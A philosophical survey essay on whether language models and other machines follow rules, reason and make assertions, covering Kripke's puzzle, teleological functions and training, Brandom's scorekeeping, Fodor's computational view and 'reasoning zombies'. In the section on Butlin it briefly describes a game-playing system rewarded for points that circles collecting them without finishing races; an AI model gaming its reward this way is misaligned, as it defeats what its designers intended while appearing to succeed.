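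Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, discuss a related example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, so each definition leads only to more symbols they don't understand. Harnad used the example against hand-written symbol systems and hoped that neural networks could help, whereas Searle's argument applies to neural networks too. A language model that has learned only from text seems to be in much the same position as the person with the dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some models can escape this problem because of how people train them.

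### Brains have no designer to consult

Kripke's argument was about brains from the start, so it is awkward to use against machines alone. No human being designed the first human brain, since the designer would already have needed one. Burgess remarks that if a god designed it, he has not told us which program he meant it to run. Feser adds that even knowing the god's intention would not help, because it would put the meaning of our thoughts in God's mind instead of ours, just as the meaning of a printed sentence lies with its readers and not in the ink.

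If we ask a person what she is doing, she will say that she is multiplying. Burgess, writing in 2016, contrasts her with a machine, which can't be asked. We can now ask a language model, and it will also say that it is multiplying. In both cases, the sceptic will want to know what makes it true that the speaker means multiplication by that word.

Ramos-Díaz, whose paper appeared in the journal *Principia*, accepts that the argument applies to every physical thing. In outline, the reasoning is:

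1. Nothing can follow two incompatible rules at the same time and in the same respect.
2. The physical properties of a thing never exclude every rule incompatible with the one it seems to follow.
3. So if physical properties alone were enough for following a rule, a thing could follow incompatible rules at the same time and in the same respect.
4. So physical properties alone are not enough for following a logical or mathematical rule.

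People do follow definite rules, Ramos-Díaz continues, or there would be no mathematics. Anyone who argued otherwise would be relying on rules of logic. Ramos-Díaz concludes that people are not wholly physical.

Premise (2) is the questionable one. Ramos-Díaz supports it by imagining that the conductor is moved, undamaged, to another planet where quidentity is the ordinary function and identity the strange one. The inhabitants judge it to be an excellent quidentity device, and nothing inside it shows that they are wrong. The example is convincing about what is inside the conductor, but the conductor's surroundings and history are physical facts too. Ramos-Díaz says that the argument also works against views that take in the surroundings, but the example doesn't establish this, and it has little bearing on history.

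Calling the mind non-physical also doesn't explain how it picks out addition. Kripke's sceptic let people cite any fact at all, including facts about experiences and irreducible states of mind, and still claimed that none of them picked out addition. Ramos-Díaz argues that something must have its rules in itself, because if the designers' intentions were physical, they would need a further interpreter, and so on without end. That may be a good reason to think the regress stops somewhere, but it doesn't explain how a mind stops it, so it gives us no way to check whether a machine could do the same.

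If the argument works, it shows that nothing in the makeup of a calculator, a language model or a brain determines which rule it follows. Someone who believes that people are wholly physical therefore can't use it to distinguish people from machines. She can accept that nobody follows definite rules, in which case machines are no different from us in this respect. Or she can look beyond the individual for what determines the rule, and whatever she finds might determine it for some machines too.

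Some followers of the philosopher David Lewis look to the functions themselves. They think certain distinctions exist in nature whether or not anyone draws them, like the planes along which a crystal splits. A jeweller's tap doesn't have to trace the whole plane for the crystal to split along it. Similarly, a few imperfect multiplications might be enough to pick out multiplication, because nultiplication doesn't follow a natural distinction. Burgess says he can only respond to this with an incredulous stare. But if this explanation did work for people, it should work for calculators too, since their answers come at least as close to multiplication as ours do.

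### Natural selection and training

We could also look to a thing's history to decide what it is for. An artificial heart is for pumping blood because its inventor built it to do that. Burgess thinks that Darwin's theory lets us say that a natural heart pumps blood, but not that it is *for* pumping blood, because natural selection has no intentions.

Many philosophers disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories on which what a mental state represents depends partly on functions of the kind biologists attribute to organs. On the usual version, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that caused them to be selected. Suppose a certain kind of brain activity helped frogs' ancestors survive by carrying information about flies. The same activity in a frog today then has the function of carrying that information,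 without anyone having to intend it, and the frog makes an error if a passing pellet sets the activity off.

Natural selection may not supply a precise enough standard. Buechner, as Feser reports him, objects that for any program natural selection might have given us, there is another with equal survival value. No ancestor of ours ever did better by multiplying than by nultiplying, because the two always gave the same answer in practice. The slipping gear is different, because if our ancestors had often needed products above 1,000, those whose brains dropped the fourth digit would have fared worse, and the slip would be a fault by selection's standard. So natural selection can distinguish between functions only if the difference mattered to some ancestor.

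The theory also makes a thing's function depend entirely on its past. A participant in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* brings up a "swamp heart", which would form by accident and pump blood like any other heart. It has no evolutionary history, so on this theory pumping isn't its function, which would be a strange thing to tell someone whose life depended on it.

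Training looks like a form of artificial selection. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that an arrangement of weights in a network gets its function from its role in reducing error during training, as a trait gets its function from its role in survival. If engineers train a network to multiply by scoring its answers against the true products, some part of the network might come to handle carrying. No engineer intended that part or knows it exists, but if it later stops carrying correctly, it fails at the task for which training preserved it.

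This only slightly weakens the view that a machine's rules belong to its makers, because the engineers still chose how to score the answers. Training also can't rule out nultiplication any better than natural selection can, because the engineers use a finite number of examples and many different functions agree on all of them.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) defends the role of makers and users against the appeal to training. It proposes that a system's function is what people design, deploy or use it for, and that each part's function is whatever it does to contribute to that. The philosopher C. Hurshman had objected that engineers can't give functions to parts they know nothing about. The paper answers with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture.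 The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and that was enough to give the minerals the function of forming the plates.

The two accounts disagree about some ordinary cases. Suppose a model trained only to predict text repeats the popular falsehood that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If its training sets the standard, it may have done well, because many texts continue that way. If the standard comes from people who use it to answer factual questions, it has made an error. The 2026 paper favors the second verdict because researchers who look inside networks usually want to explain how well they perform the tasks we now give them. That is a sensible reason for researchers to talk this way, but it doesn't show whether the model has a standard of its own. Users also have different purposes, and the same sentence is a success for a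 novelist who wants a character to hold mistaken beliefs. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, asks which user gets to decide what a computer computes, and leaves the question open.

Further training might bring the model's own standard closer to truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when people rate a model's answers and developers train it on those ratings, its internal states can acquire the function of matching the world, not just other text. *Are language models rational?* (2024) reaches a similar view about models whose developers deliberately train them on true text. If truth is part of the model's purpose, then perhaps its internal states are supposed to be true, and so may count as beliefs.

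Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, doubts that the theory carries over in this way. He argues that it became credible by explaining creatures without language that were selected for things like feeding and fleeing, whereas language models are selected for producing adequate language. This seems to me a real worry for training on ratings. A model may get a high rating for a convincing falsehood, whereas a frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

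### Whether a made origin matters

Berkich, in *Machine Intentions*, describes an argument that concerns action as well as meaning. On this argument, a machine works to a design specification, so any agency it has is at most derived from the designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer.

The way people learn gives us reason to doubt that a machine's rules belong to its makers just because they made it. A child who learns from a teacher what counts as multiplying correctly might find, years later, that he wrote 54 for 7 × 8 on an old worksheet. She learned the standard from him, but she can use it to correct him. Or suppose that biologists followed a plan to assemble a human embryo from chemicals, and a family brought up the child in the ordinary way. It would be very odd to say that the child's conclusions belonged to the biologists.

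A programmer who believed that 7 × 8 was 54 might be surprised when her calculator showed 56. The calculator would be right, but only because she intended it to multiply. If another calculator gives wrong products with correct last digits, and its owner decides to keep it just for finding last digits, it is no longer broken, though nothing inside it has changed. By contrast, a teacher can't make a grown-up former pupil right or wrong about 7 × 8 by changing his mind about what he taught her for. The important difference is therefore that the calculator's standard still depends on what other people want from it, which may or may not be true of a given made thing.

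A machine that corrected itself might have a standard that doesn't depend on other people in this way. *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* suggests that when a system has mechanisms that compensate for disturbances, whatever they work to keep stable defines what counts as the system being broken, even if no one explicitly intended it. For example, a calculator could work out every product by two methods and start again whenever the results differed. Kripke could ask why the second method counts as a check rather than one more step in computing some odd function, but he could ask the same about a person who adds up a column of figures twice.

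Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that some kinds of training give a system goals and others don't. In supervised learning, which produces spam filters and translation tools, a system learns to give the right output for each input. In reinforcement learning, its outputs also affect what inputs it gets next, and training favours outputs that lead to good results later. Butlin thinks reinforcement learning gives rise to goals, and so to minimal agents. Suppose designers reward a game-playing system for points, hoping that it will learn to win races, and it learns to circle collecting points without ever finishing. The system is doing well by the standard set by its training, even though it is failing to do what its designers intended. Someone who insists that only the designers' standard is real has to explain why the frog, which had no designer, can make an error about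 a fly.

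## The view that reasoning is answering to others for what one says

Perhaps the standard by which a person's steps are right or wrong comes from the people around her. Kripke read Wittgenstein as giving this answer to his puzzle about addition and quaddition. People agree about sums, teach their children to agree, and correct anyone who says that 68 + 57 is 5. A person means addition if her answers count as correct in that shared practice.

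Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, recalls a related example of Wittgenstein's. Someone writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation comes back. If nobody could ever check her use of the sign, there would be no difference between using it correctly and only thinking that she had. Wittgenstein concluded that "S" would have no meaning.

Sellars, and later the philosopher Robert Brandom, applied this idea to reasoning. On their view, reasoners belong to a practice in which people make claims, ask each other for reasons, and hold each other to what they have said. Sellars called this setting the "space of reasons". Whether a machine reasons, on this view, depends on whether it can take part in the practice.

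### Pattern-governed behaviour

Sellars needed to explain how anyone joins such a practice. A child can't learn her first language by being told its rules, because she would already need another language to understand them. Yet it isn't a coincidence that she ends up speaking as the rules require. To deal with this problem, Sellars introduced a middle category, pattern-governed behaviour, which Janović and Babič (2026) describe in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*. Reinforcement produces the pattern, and the child need not intend it.

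Suppose a girl's parents smile when she looks at the rain and says the streets will be wet, and correct her when she says they will be dry. After a while she goes from "it has been raining" to "the streets are wet" without thinking of a rule. Sellars called this a material inference, one that is good because of what the sentences are about rather than their logical form. At first only the parents know how she ought to speak. Later she learns the standard herself and can use it to criticize her own remarks and theirs.

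The first part of this account fits language models well. Training strengthens a model's tendency to continue "it has been raining, so" the way people do, whether or not the model intends anything. Janović and Babič think it hardly takes a philosophical argument to show that a chatbot's behaviour is pattern-governed.

They also point out two differences between how a child and a model learn. A child hears a fairly small selection of words, and people point to some of the things the words stand for, whereas a model trains on an enormous amount of mostly unselected text. The model is also trained by an algorithm rather than by a community. This second difference seems more important, because parents try to get a child to say what is right, while a network in its first stage of training is rewarded for matching the next word of a text even if the text is wrong. People who rate a model's answers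 in later training are more like the parents.

Janović and Babič then ask whether chatbots follow rules implicitly, as people do when they speak correctly without being able to state the grammar, or merely conform to them. They use the philosopher Paul Horwich's account, on which a word's meaning comes from an "ideal law" that describes how a community uses it. Chatbots do well by this measure because they use most words almost exactly as the community does. Horwich also considered another mark of rule following, the ability to correct oneself by acting against one's first inclination. Janović and Babič think chatbots are weak at this because they revise an answer only when a user prompts them to.

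They conclude by doubting that chatbots follow rules even implicitly, but then soften this. If a system can capture a community's use of words so well, they say, one may wonder whether meaning requires understanding. They expect this doubt to grow once similar systems have sensors and can act on their surroundings.

Their point about self-correction looks dated. Reasoning models often abandon a line of argument in their written steps before any user objects, as Kempt and Lavie describe. The girl's parents trained her to correct herself, so the models' habit doesn't seem to count for less if it too came from training.

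### Commitments, entitlements and the score

Brandom thinks that a trained pattern of response is not yet a claim. His example is a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. We can learn from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we learn the temperature from a thermometer. But the parrot has undertaken no commitments, whereas a person who says that a thing is red has committed herself to its being coloured and ruled out its being green, and we can ask her how she knows. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) use this example against AI in *The Testimony Gap*.

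According to Brandom, to assert something is to take on a commitment and let other people hold you to it. The commitment extends to whatever follows from the claim, even if the speaker hasn't noticed. Someone who says that a wire is pure copper is committed to its conducting electricity, and she can't consistently add that it is aluminium. Whether she is entitled to her claim depends on whether she can defend it. Other people keep track of what she is committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

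Commitments extend to actions as well. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but has no idea that this is a reason to grab a favourite toy and get out. The child has said the sentence without understanding what it means.

A short conversation shows how the score changes. It uses Brandom's example that redness is a sign of ripeness in a raspberry but of unripeness in a blackberry, which Muhammad also discusses in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*. Owen phones Ruth from his garden and tells her he has found a red berry.

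1. Ruth says that it is ripe. She is now committed to its being ripe, and so to its being ready to pick. Owen treats her as entitled to this for the moment.
2. Owen asks why she thinks so. Her commitments are the same, but she owes him a reason.
3. Ruth answers that raspberries turn red when they ripen. She is now also committed to the berry's being a raspberry. If it is one, she is entitled to say that it is ripe.
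4. Owen tells her that it is growing on a blackberry bush. Ruth is still committed to its being ripe, but if she accepts what he says, she has lost her entitlement.
5. Ruth takes back her claim and says that the berry is unripe. "Raspberry" and "ripe" come off her score, and "blackberry" and "unripe" go on. If she tells Owen next week that red blackberries are ready to pick, he can remind her of this conversation.

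Owen and Ruth may keep different scores. Owen already knew about the bush, so after Ruth's first remark he could say that she had called an unripe blackberry ripe, though she would not have described her claim that way.

Ruth makes an inference at the first move and revises it at the last. On this view, both steps are inferences because she is answerable for them. If she had gone through the same steps silently, she would have been doing in private what she had learned to do with other people, and she could still have been asked to defend her conclusion.

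### The same conversation with a language model

Suppose Owen types the same remarks to a language model, and it replies with Ruth's words. Philosophers who accept Brandom's theory disagree about how to keep score in this exchange.

| Move | Score if the model is a player | Score if only people are players |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes that the berry is ripe. | The model is committed to its being ripe. | The model is committed to nothing. Owen is committed only if he adopts the claim. |
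| Owen asks why. | The model owes him a reason. | Nobody owes him a reason, but he would owe one to anyone he had told. |
| The model writes that raspberries turn red when they ripen. | It is also committed to the berry's being a raspberry. | Owen has a possible reason, which he can accept or reject. |
| Owen writes that it is a blackberry. | The model loses its entitlement to "ripe". | Owen can't use the reason. |
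| The model writes that it was wrong and the berry is unripe. | It has withdrawn one commitment and undertaken another. | The model had nothing to withdraw. Owen may adopt the new claim. |

Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, supports the possibility described in the middle column. He argues that an AI system enters the space of reasons if it can take part in this exchange of reasons, and that the complexity of neural networks is no obstacle. The point about complexity is convincing, since Owen doesn't understand Ruth's brain either, and he finds out why she thinks the berry is ripe by asking her. But Marchettoni's conclusion depends on the system being able to take part, and people who put models in the last column deny that writing Ruth's replies counts as taking part.

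Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, thinks people who credit language models with inferences make a mistake that Brandom calls "regularism", which is to think that following a rule is just behaving regularly. A child's teachers treat her as having committed herself to something, and expect her to answer for it. Training a model, even on human ratings, only adjusts it to statistical patterns in words, so when the model retracts a claim, it simulates a retraction. Sambrotta proposes calling a model's utterances "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions without the commitments.

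This argument depends too much on the word "statistical". One could also describe the girl's learning as a gradual adjustment of connections in her brain, and Brandom's theory was supposed to explain her standing as a speaker without reference to her brain. Sambrotta's better point is that the girl's teachers hold her answerable for what she says, whereas a person who rates a model's answers usually just picks the better one. But that describes how people treat models during training, and Owen may treat the model quite differently when he asks it why the berry is ripe.

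### Muhammad's test

Muhammad tried keeping score on a real exchange from November 2025, after asking Claude Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The answer contained four main commitments: that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, that AI companions give some people genuine comfort, that they also carry risks such as dependency, and that governments should therefore regulate them, since a ban would be disproportionate.

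Muhammad then asked the model to think again using the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". It agreed that companies might exploit lonely people, but it still opposed a ban, because we regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that if companies manipulate people's choices, the appeal to free choice can't support the conclusion as it did before. The model didn't revise that appeal or explain why the comparison with social media still held.

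The third prompt stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model wrote that this would contradict the benefits it had described, and that a ban would become more defensible if the harms were severe and widespread. But it never wrote that its earlier claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described how a rational speaker would revise her view but did not properly revise its own.

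The objection to the second answer is stronger than the objection to the third. Muhammad had only stipulated the studies, so a careful person might also have said what she would conclude *if* they were right. Muhammad grants that many people would hedge the same way, but replies that others can later hold them to what they said, while nothing similar binds Claude. That may be true, but then the hedging doesn't separate Claude from a person, and three prompts in one conversation couldn't show whether anything binds Claude afterwards.

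Hedging makes it harder to keep track of what a speaker is committed to. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) points out that a model can avoid contradicting itself by giving a low probability both to a conclusion and to its denial. The paper therefore measures commitment and consistency separately, and proposes that improving one often makes the other worse. Someone who avoids retractions by never taking a position is hardly taking part in the conversation.

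### What gives a speaker this standing

Brandom's theory can seem to imply that a speaker is whoever other speakers treat as one. If so, many language models may already be speakers. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that users can't make sense of their exchanges with a chatbot unless they treat the chatbot itself as responsible for its words. We must then either broaden our notion of responsibility or deny that chatbots really speak, and the paper favors the first option.

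Fenoglio also thinks that standing comes from a place in a practice, but concludes that models have no standing. In a conversation between a person and a model, only the person decides whether an answer is correct, and only people bear the consequences of relying on it. Fenoglio argues that no behaviour could show that a model has standing, because standing isn't an ability, and that more capable models make this easier to forget. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system a place of its own.

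Being treated as a reasoner can't be all there is to being one. If a village consulted Brandom's parrot about everything and blamed it for its mistakes, the parrot still wouldn't know that red things aren't green. And courts in the American South once refused to hear enslaved people testify against white defendants, but those people could reason perfectly well. Brandom can answer the parrot case, because on his view recognition has to go both ways. Ruth counts as a good chess player only if she is recognized as one by people whose judgment of chess she recognizes, and the parrot recognizes nobody. But this answer appeals to an ability the parrot lacks. The courts' mistake also suggests that people can be wrong to withhold recognition, and the obvious explanation is that the people the courts excluded could give and assess reasons.

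So ability must matter, and some of the relevant abilities can be tested. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) proposes a measure of whether models accept what follows from their claims. For example, a model that says Paris is the capital of France shouldn't then deny that Paris is a city in France. A player must also keep track of other people's claims. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) examines which statements language models expect of an imagined speaker called Robin. Their answers fit a norm that she may assert only what she believes. For instance, they allow her to assert that a skywalk isn't safe if she believes this, even when her evidence suggests it is.

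Fenoglio would say that such results show only what models produce, and that people still have to assess it. He likewise thinks that the conventions groups of models settle on in experiments become norms only when people take them up. This seems to follow only if we assume from the start that only human assessments count. If two people alone on an island corrected each other's words, we would say they had norms of their own, even if no one else adopted them.

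Sparrow and Flenady allow that ChatGPT can sometimes report that red things are coloured and not green, which the parrot can't do. But they object that it can't stop when a light turns red. This objection is much weaker now that models run as agents, since an agent that reports a fault in a program can then repair it. Their main argument is that asserting something means being responsible for it, and machines can't be held morally responsible. They conclude that a machine's output gives us a reason to believe something only if a person vouches for it.

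Butlin and Viebahn (2025) make the link between assertion and responsibility more precise. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out their view that a speaker must be open to sanctions from the people it talks to, which requires three things:

- The people it talks to keep track of its credibility.
- It is sensitive to their doing so.
- Losing credibility is bad for it.

Chatbots meet the first condition, and some may meet the second, because training on human ratings shapes how they answer. Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots fail the third. They support this view by imagining a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer meets the first two conditions but clearly doesn't assert anything.

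The example doesn't establish that the thermometer is disqualified by its lack of interests, because it also can't say what follows from its reading, give a reason for it, or tell a good complaint from a bad one. A language model can at least appear to do all of these. It also isn't obvious that a speaker must have something to lose. A dying man who tells his nurse where he hid the money may not care whether she believes him, but he has still made a claim, and she can challenge it by pointing out that the house he mentions burned down years ago.

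Williams and Bayne prefer to treat assertion as a matter of degree. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today has partly asserted something, although she is barely aware of her reputation for telling the truth. They think chatbots are also "proto-asserters", with a different mix of the abilities assertion involves. Sambrotta replies that models respond to a different kind of norm, so they lack even a partial grasp of the norms of inference. But if the test is what a speaker can do when challenged, partial success is some evidence of a partial grasp.

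### Retraction and memory

A retraction at the end of Owen's conversation is better evidence that the model was following reasons if it wouldn't have retracted its claim after just any reply. Suppose Owen had written that the berry was a raspberry after all, and that he had found it on a Tuesday. Someone who was following the reasons would still say it was ripe. If the model retracted that claim anyway, its retraction in the original conversation probably had little to do with the facts about blackberries. Owen could also check whether the model applied the correction later, by asking it which berries to pick for a pie.

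Passing these tests would make the model a better player by Marchettoni's standard. It wouldn't satisfy Fenoglio, who would say that people were still the only ones keeping score, or Butlin and Viebahn, because the model might have nothing at stake.

Memory across conversations matters less than it may seem. A person who forgets a promise has still made it, and her friends can remind her. Owen could paste last week's conversation into a new one and ask the model to explain itself. Ruth differs from the model because there is no doubt about who made her earlier claim. A company may run the same model in thousands of conversations at once, and in one of them it may be telling somebody that red blackberries are ripe. A lasting record of Owen's conversations would give him a single history to hold the model to, but it wouldn't settle whether claims made in other conversations belong on the same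 score.

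## The view that reasoning is a process a machine can carry out

In the case of Owen's berry, someone who thinks of reasoning as a process would ask how Ruth, or the language model, got from "raspberries turn red when they ripen" to "it is ripe", rather than whose score the claim belongs on. On this view, the model reasoned if it got there by the right kind of steps, even if engineers designed every part of it and nobody ever holds it to its answer.

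The difficulty for this view is that a conclusion follows from its premises because of what they mean, but a machine can't respond to meaning, only to things like voltages or the shapes of marks. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that logic and computers together had shown how to overcome this difficulty.

### How a machine can preserve truth by form alone

A machine could be built whose only function is to take two sentences joined by "and" and delete the "and" and everything after it. Given "it rained and the wind blew", it would print "it rained". The rule depends only on the position of a word, and the machine has no information about weather. But whenever the input is true, the output is also true, because "A and B" is true only if A is true.

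English is too untidy for this to work every time. If someone types "bread and butter is fattening", the machine prints "bread". Logicians therefore use artificial languages in which the shape of a sentence always shows its logical structure. With a few more rules of the same kind, a machine can carry out long proofs.

Smithies, in *The Rationality of Deductive Inference*, sets out how Fodor applied this idea to thinking:

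1. Beliefs are physical structures that can cause things to happen.
2. In a deductive inference, some of these structures cause another.
3. What they cause depends only on their form, and not on what they mean.
4. But their form corresponds to what they mean, as the position of "and" does in the example.
5. So steps that depend only on form can lead reliably from premises to what follows from them.

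This explanation does not require the structures to be made of brain cells. If it fully explains human inference, a machine with structures of the same kind can infer too.

Smithies doubts that this view is the whole truth, because it seems we could build Fodor's machine without building a rational thinker. He quotes the philosopher Bill Brewer, who objects that if a reliable mechanism merely pushed someone from belief to belief, her conclusions would seem to her like "a succession of mere hunches". Michael Dummett similarly argued that when we check that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones by an approved rule, we become convinced that the proof is correct but come little closer to understanding it.

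Dummett's point is true, but it helps the critics less than it seems to. A student who works through a proof line by line without grasping its overall plan still makes an inference at each line, and a machine that lacks this kind of understanding might do the same. Brewer's objection is more serious because it applies to single steps. Brewer holds that a reasoner must see that her premises support her conclusion, and defenders of the process view have to either meet that demand or reject it.

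### Bare inferential transitions

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do some of each. They call the basic steps of inference "bare inferential transitions", and they think a step from one mental state to another is of this kind if it meets three conditions:

1. Both states are discursive, which means that they have parts in the way a sentence does. There is a right way to divide "bananas are often yellow" into meaningful parts, and "bana" is not one of them. A photograph of a banana can be cut up anywhere, and each piece will still show part of the scene.
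2. The system has a built-in rule, and the states fit that rule because of how their parts are arranged.
3. Nothing else intervenes to produce the second state.

A rule is built in if, other things being equal, the system produces a representation that fits the rule's outcome whenever it has one that fits the rule's condition. Damage, lack of memory or interference from another system can prevent this, but a belief or a wish can't. Someone who wants coffee and thinks there is some in the kitchen may stay where she is because she also thinks there is a wasp there. But if she thinks that it rained, and that if it rained the streets are wet, wanting to wear her suede shoes can't stop her from concluding that the streets are wet.

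That inference has the form modus ponens, in which "P" and "if P then Q" lead to "Q". Her two thoughts are discursive, so they meet the first condition. They meet the second because the thought "it rained" matches the part of the other thought between "if" and "then", and her built-in rule produces a thought that matches the part after "then". The rule would work the same way on thoughts about zebras. The third condition would fail if a blow to the head had made her think the streets were wet at that moment.

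Association, unlike inference, links thoughts by habit. If someone eats a banana every morning and looks forward to it every evening, thinking "I will eat a banana tomorrow" may come to trigger "I will eat something yellow tomorrow". The second thought follows from the first, given that bananas are yellow, but by now habit produces it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose a way to tell the difference. Suppose he discovers that bananas are really red and that he has been the victim of an elaborate prank. He will stop drawing the conclusion if he was inferring it, but if he was associating, the link will even then fade only after he has had one thought many times without the other.

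Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that even unconscious changes of mind can be inferences. Students who go through a humiliating initiation to join a fraternity often like it more than students who got in easily. If association explained their attitudes, we would expect the opposite, since the humiliation should spoil their feelings about the group. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that such a student reasons from the beliefs that he isn't stupid, and that he would be stupid to go through this for a mediocre group. They cite a finding that the effect disappears in people who have a low opinion of themselves, as it should if they lack the first belief.

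Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account is narrower than Sellars's. The girl whose parents trained her to go from rain to wet streets was making what Sellars called a material inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say she is inferring only if she also has the thought that if it rains, the streets get wet, and uses that thought. Otherwise she has an association, though it may feel to her exactly like an inference.

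They think that a built-in rule also does most of what Boghossian wanted "taking" to do, which was to let a rule guide the thinker so that she doesn't reach her conclusion by chance. If modus ponens is built into her mind, she draws the conclusion because of that rule, and in this sense she implicitly takes her premises to support the conclusion. Requiring her also to judge the rule valid would start Lewis Carroll's regress.

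Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also describe a richer kind of taking, in which a person takes the premises to support the conclusion explicitly as well as implicitly. Most people would be ready to think "it rained, *therefore* the streets are wet". A logician who has convinced herself that modus ponens is invalid still makes the same step, but she won't endorse it, so she takes the premises to support the conclusion only implicitly.

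This partly answers Boghossian's argument about a creature built to go straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem. A rule that produces that theorem depends on the subject matter, so it isn't a logical rule, and the creature's step would not be a bare inferential transition. But another creature might have a built-in rule that turns any thought into its negation, so that whenever it thought it had rained, it would then think it hadn't. That rule is formal, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum leave open whether a mind's logic has to be a good one. Yet it is very hard to believe that this creature takes the rain to support the claim that it didn't rain. So a built-in rule may amount to taking only if it is at least roughly a good rule, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum wanted to describe inference without saying which rules are good.

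Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also set Kripke's puzzle aside, though they deny that it leaves us with no way to identify errors. Suppose a thinker normally follows modus ponens, but a certain knock on the head makes her conclude that Bob Dylan is Jesus. A sceptic could say that her real rule has an exception for such knocks. They reply that the knock affects her at the level of neurons, so it interferes with her psychological rules and isn't part of them. This reply handles the knock on the head well but is less helpful with a worn gear in a calculator. Everything the calculator does depends on its gears, so we have to know which of their movements count as interference.

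The hand-written logic program described earlier seems to pass all three tests. It stores sentences with parts, has a general procedure for "if", and prints its answer because of that procedure. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are writing about thoughts, and they assume, as Fodor does, that thoughts have meanings. Someone who agrees with Searle that the program's symbols mean something only to its users can accept the whole account and still deny that the program infers. The process view therefore needs an explanation of where meaning comes from. It doesn't need a separate one for machines, because nobody has shown that brains get their meanings in a way that machines couldn't.

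### Inference by similarity

Some philosophers think an animal without language can infer, even if it has no thoughts of the form "if P then Q". Cameron Buckner's example is lions that hunt giraffes in sandy riverbeds. In *Rational Inference* (2019), he treats such inferences as a sophisticated way of sorting things by similarity.

Suppose a lioness sees a giraffe struggling in the sand. It resembles dangerous giraffes in most respects, but it can't easily run or kick, so it resembles easy prey in the respects that matter now. On Buckner's view, if she weighs these similarities and attacks, she has drawn a conclusion about this giraffe. She didn't need a formal rule to do this, and no rule about the word "if" would have told her which similarities to look for.

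Melis (2026) also thinks that animals can take premises to support a conclusion. In *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, Melis argues for an unreflective kind of taking and sees inference, in people and other animals, as an attempt to get an accurate and coherent picture of the world.

Buckner's account would count machines with nothing like sentences inside them as reasoning, but it risks counting too many. A spam filter compares a new message with old ones and puts it in a category, but few people would say that it has concluded anything. The Brains Blog's *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) suggests replacing a sharp line with a scale that runs from steps that are merely caused to a person's conscious inferences in words. A step's place on the scale depends on factors such as the kind of system that makes it, the information it draws on and what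 the system uses the result for. The lioness uses what she knows about giraffes, sand and her own safety, and her judgment affects what she does next, while the filter uses a few features of the message and moves it to a folder.

That is a sensible way to compare the two, but if it is right, "does this machine reason?" may often have no yes-or-no answer. It would also undermine the claim that people and machines differ in kind, since a machine could move along the scale by using more information and doing more with it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would resist this because they think inference and association are different kinds of process, however flexible the association becomes.

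### Reasoning zombies

Computer scientists need a definition of reasoning that they can apply to a program. In *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, Lawrence and Maasch (2025) define it as selecting rules and applying them to earlier beliefs and current evidence to update those beliefs in a principled way. A programmer may supply the rules, or the system may learn them. Lawrence and Maasch repeated the thesis in *What is AI reasoning?* (2026) at a machine-learning conference in Seoul.

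In their notation, a reasoner's state at step *t* consists of its beliefs *B*, its evidence *E* and its rules *R*. At each step, it uses one rule, *r*, to update its beliefs and another, *m*, to update the rules themselves:

- B(t+1) = r(B(t), E(t+1))
- R(t+1) = m(R(t), B(t+1), E(t+1))

Suppose a system believes that if it rained, the streets are wet, and has modus ponens among its rules. It then receives the evidence that it rained. Applying modus ponens gives it the new belief that the streets are wet. The second rule may leave the system's rules unchanged, but in a system that learns, it could change them.

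Lawrence and Maasch call a step "valid" if it results from applying one of the system's rules exactly. (Logicians use the word differently, for arguments whose conclusions follow from their premises.) A system can apply a rule exactly and still reach an uncertain conclusion. Suppose it assigns a probability of 30% to rain last night, and a probability of 100% to wet streets if it rained and 10% if it didn't. When it learns that the streets are wet, it applies Bayes' rule and raises the probability of rain to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07), or about 81%.

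A "reasoning zombie" is a system that looks like a reasoner from the outside but has no valid reasoning steps inside. It differs from the zombie in The Pursuit of Liberalism's essay, which lacked an inner life. Lawrence and Maasch say that reasoning need not involve understanding or consciousness. They think some imperfect reasoning zombies already exist, but they don't settle whether today's reasoning models are among them. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, comes closer to saying they are, arguing that language models only reproduce statistical regularities and have no built-in logical rules.

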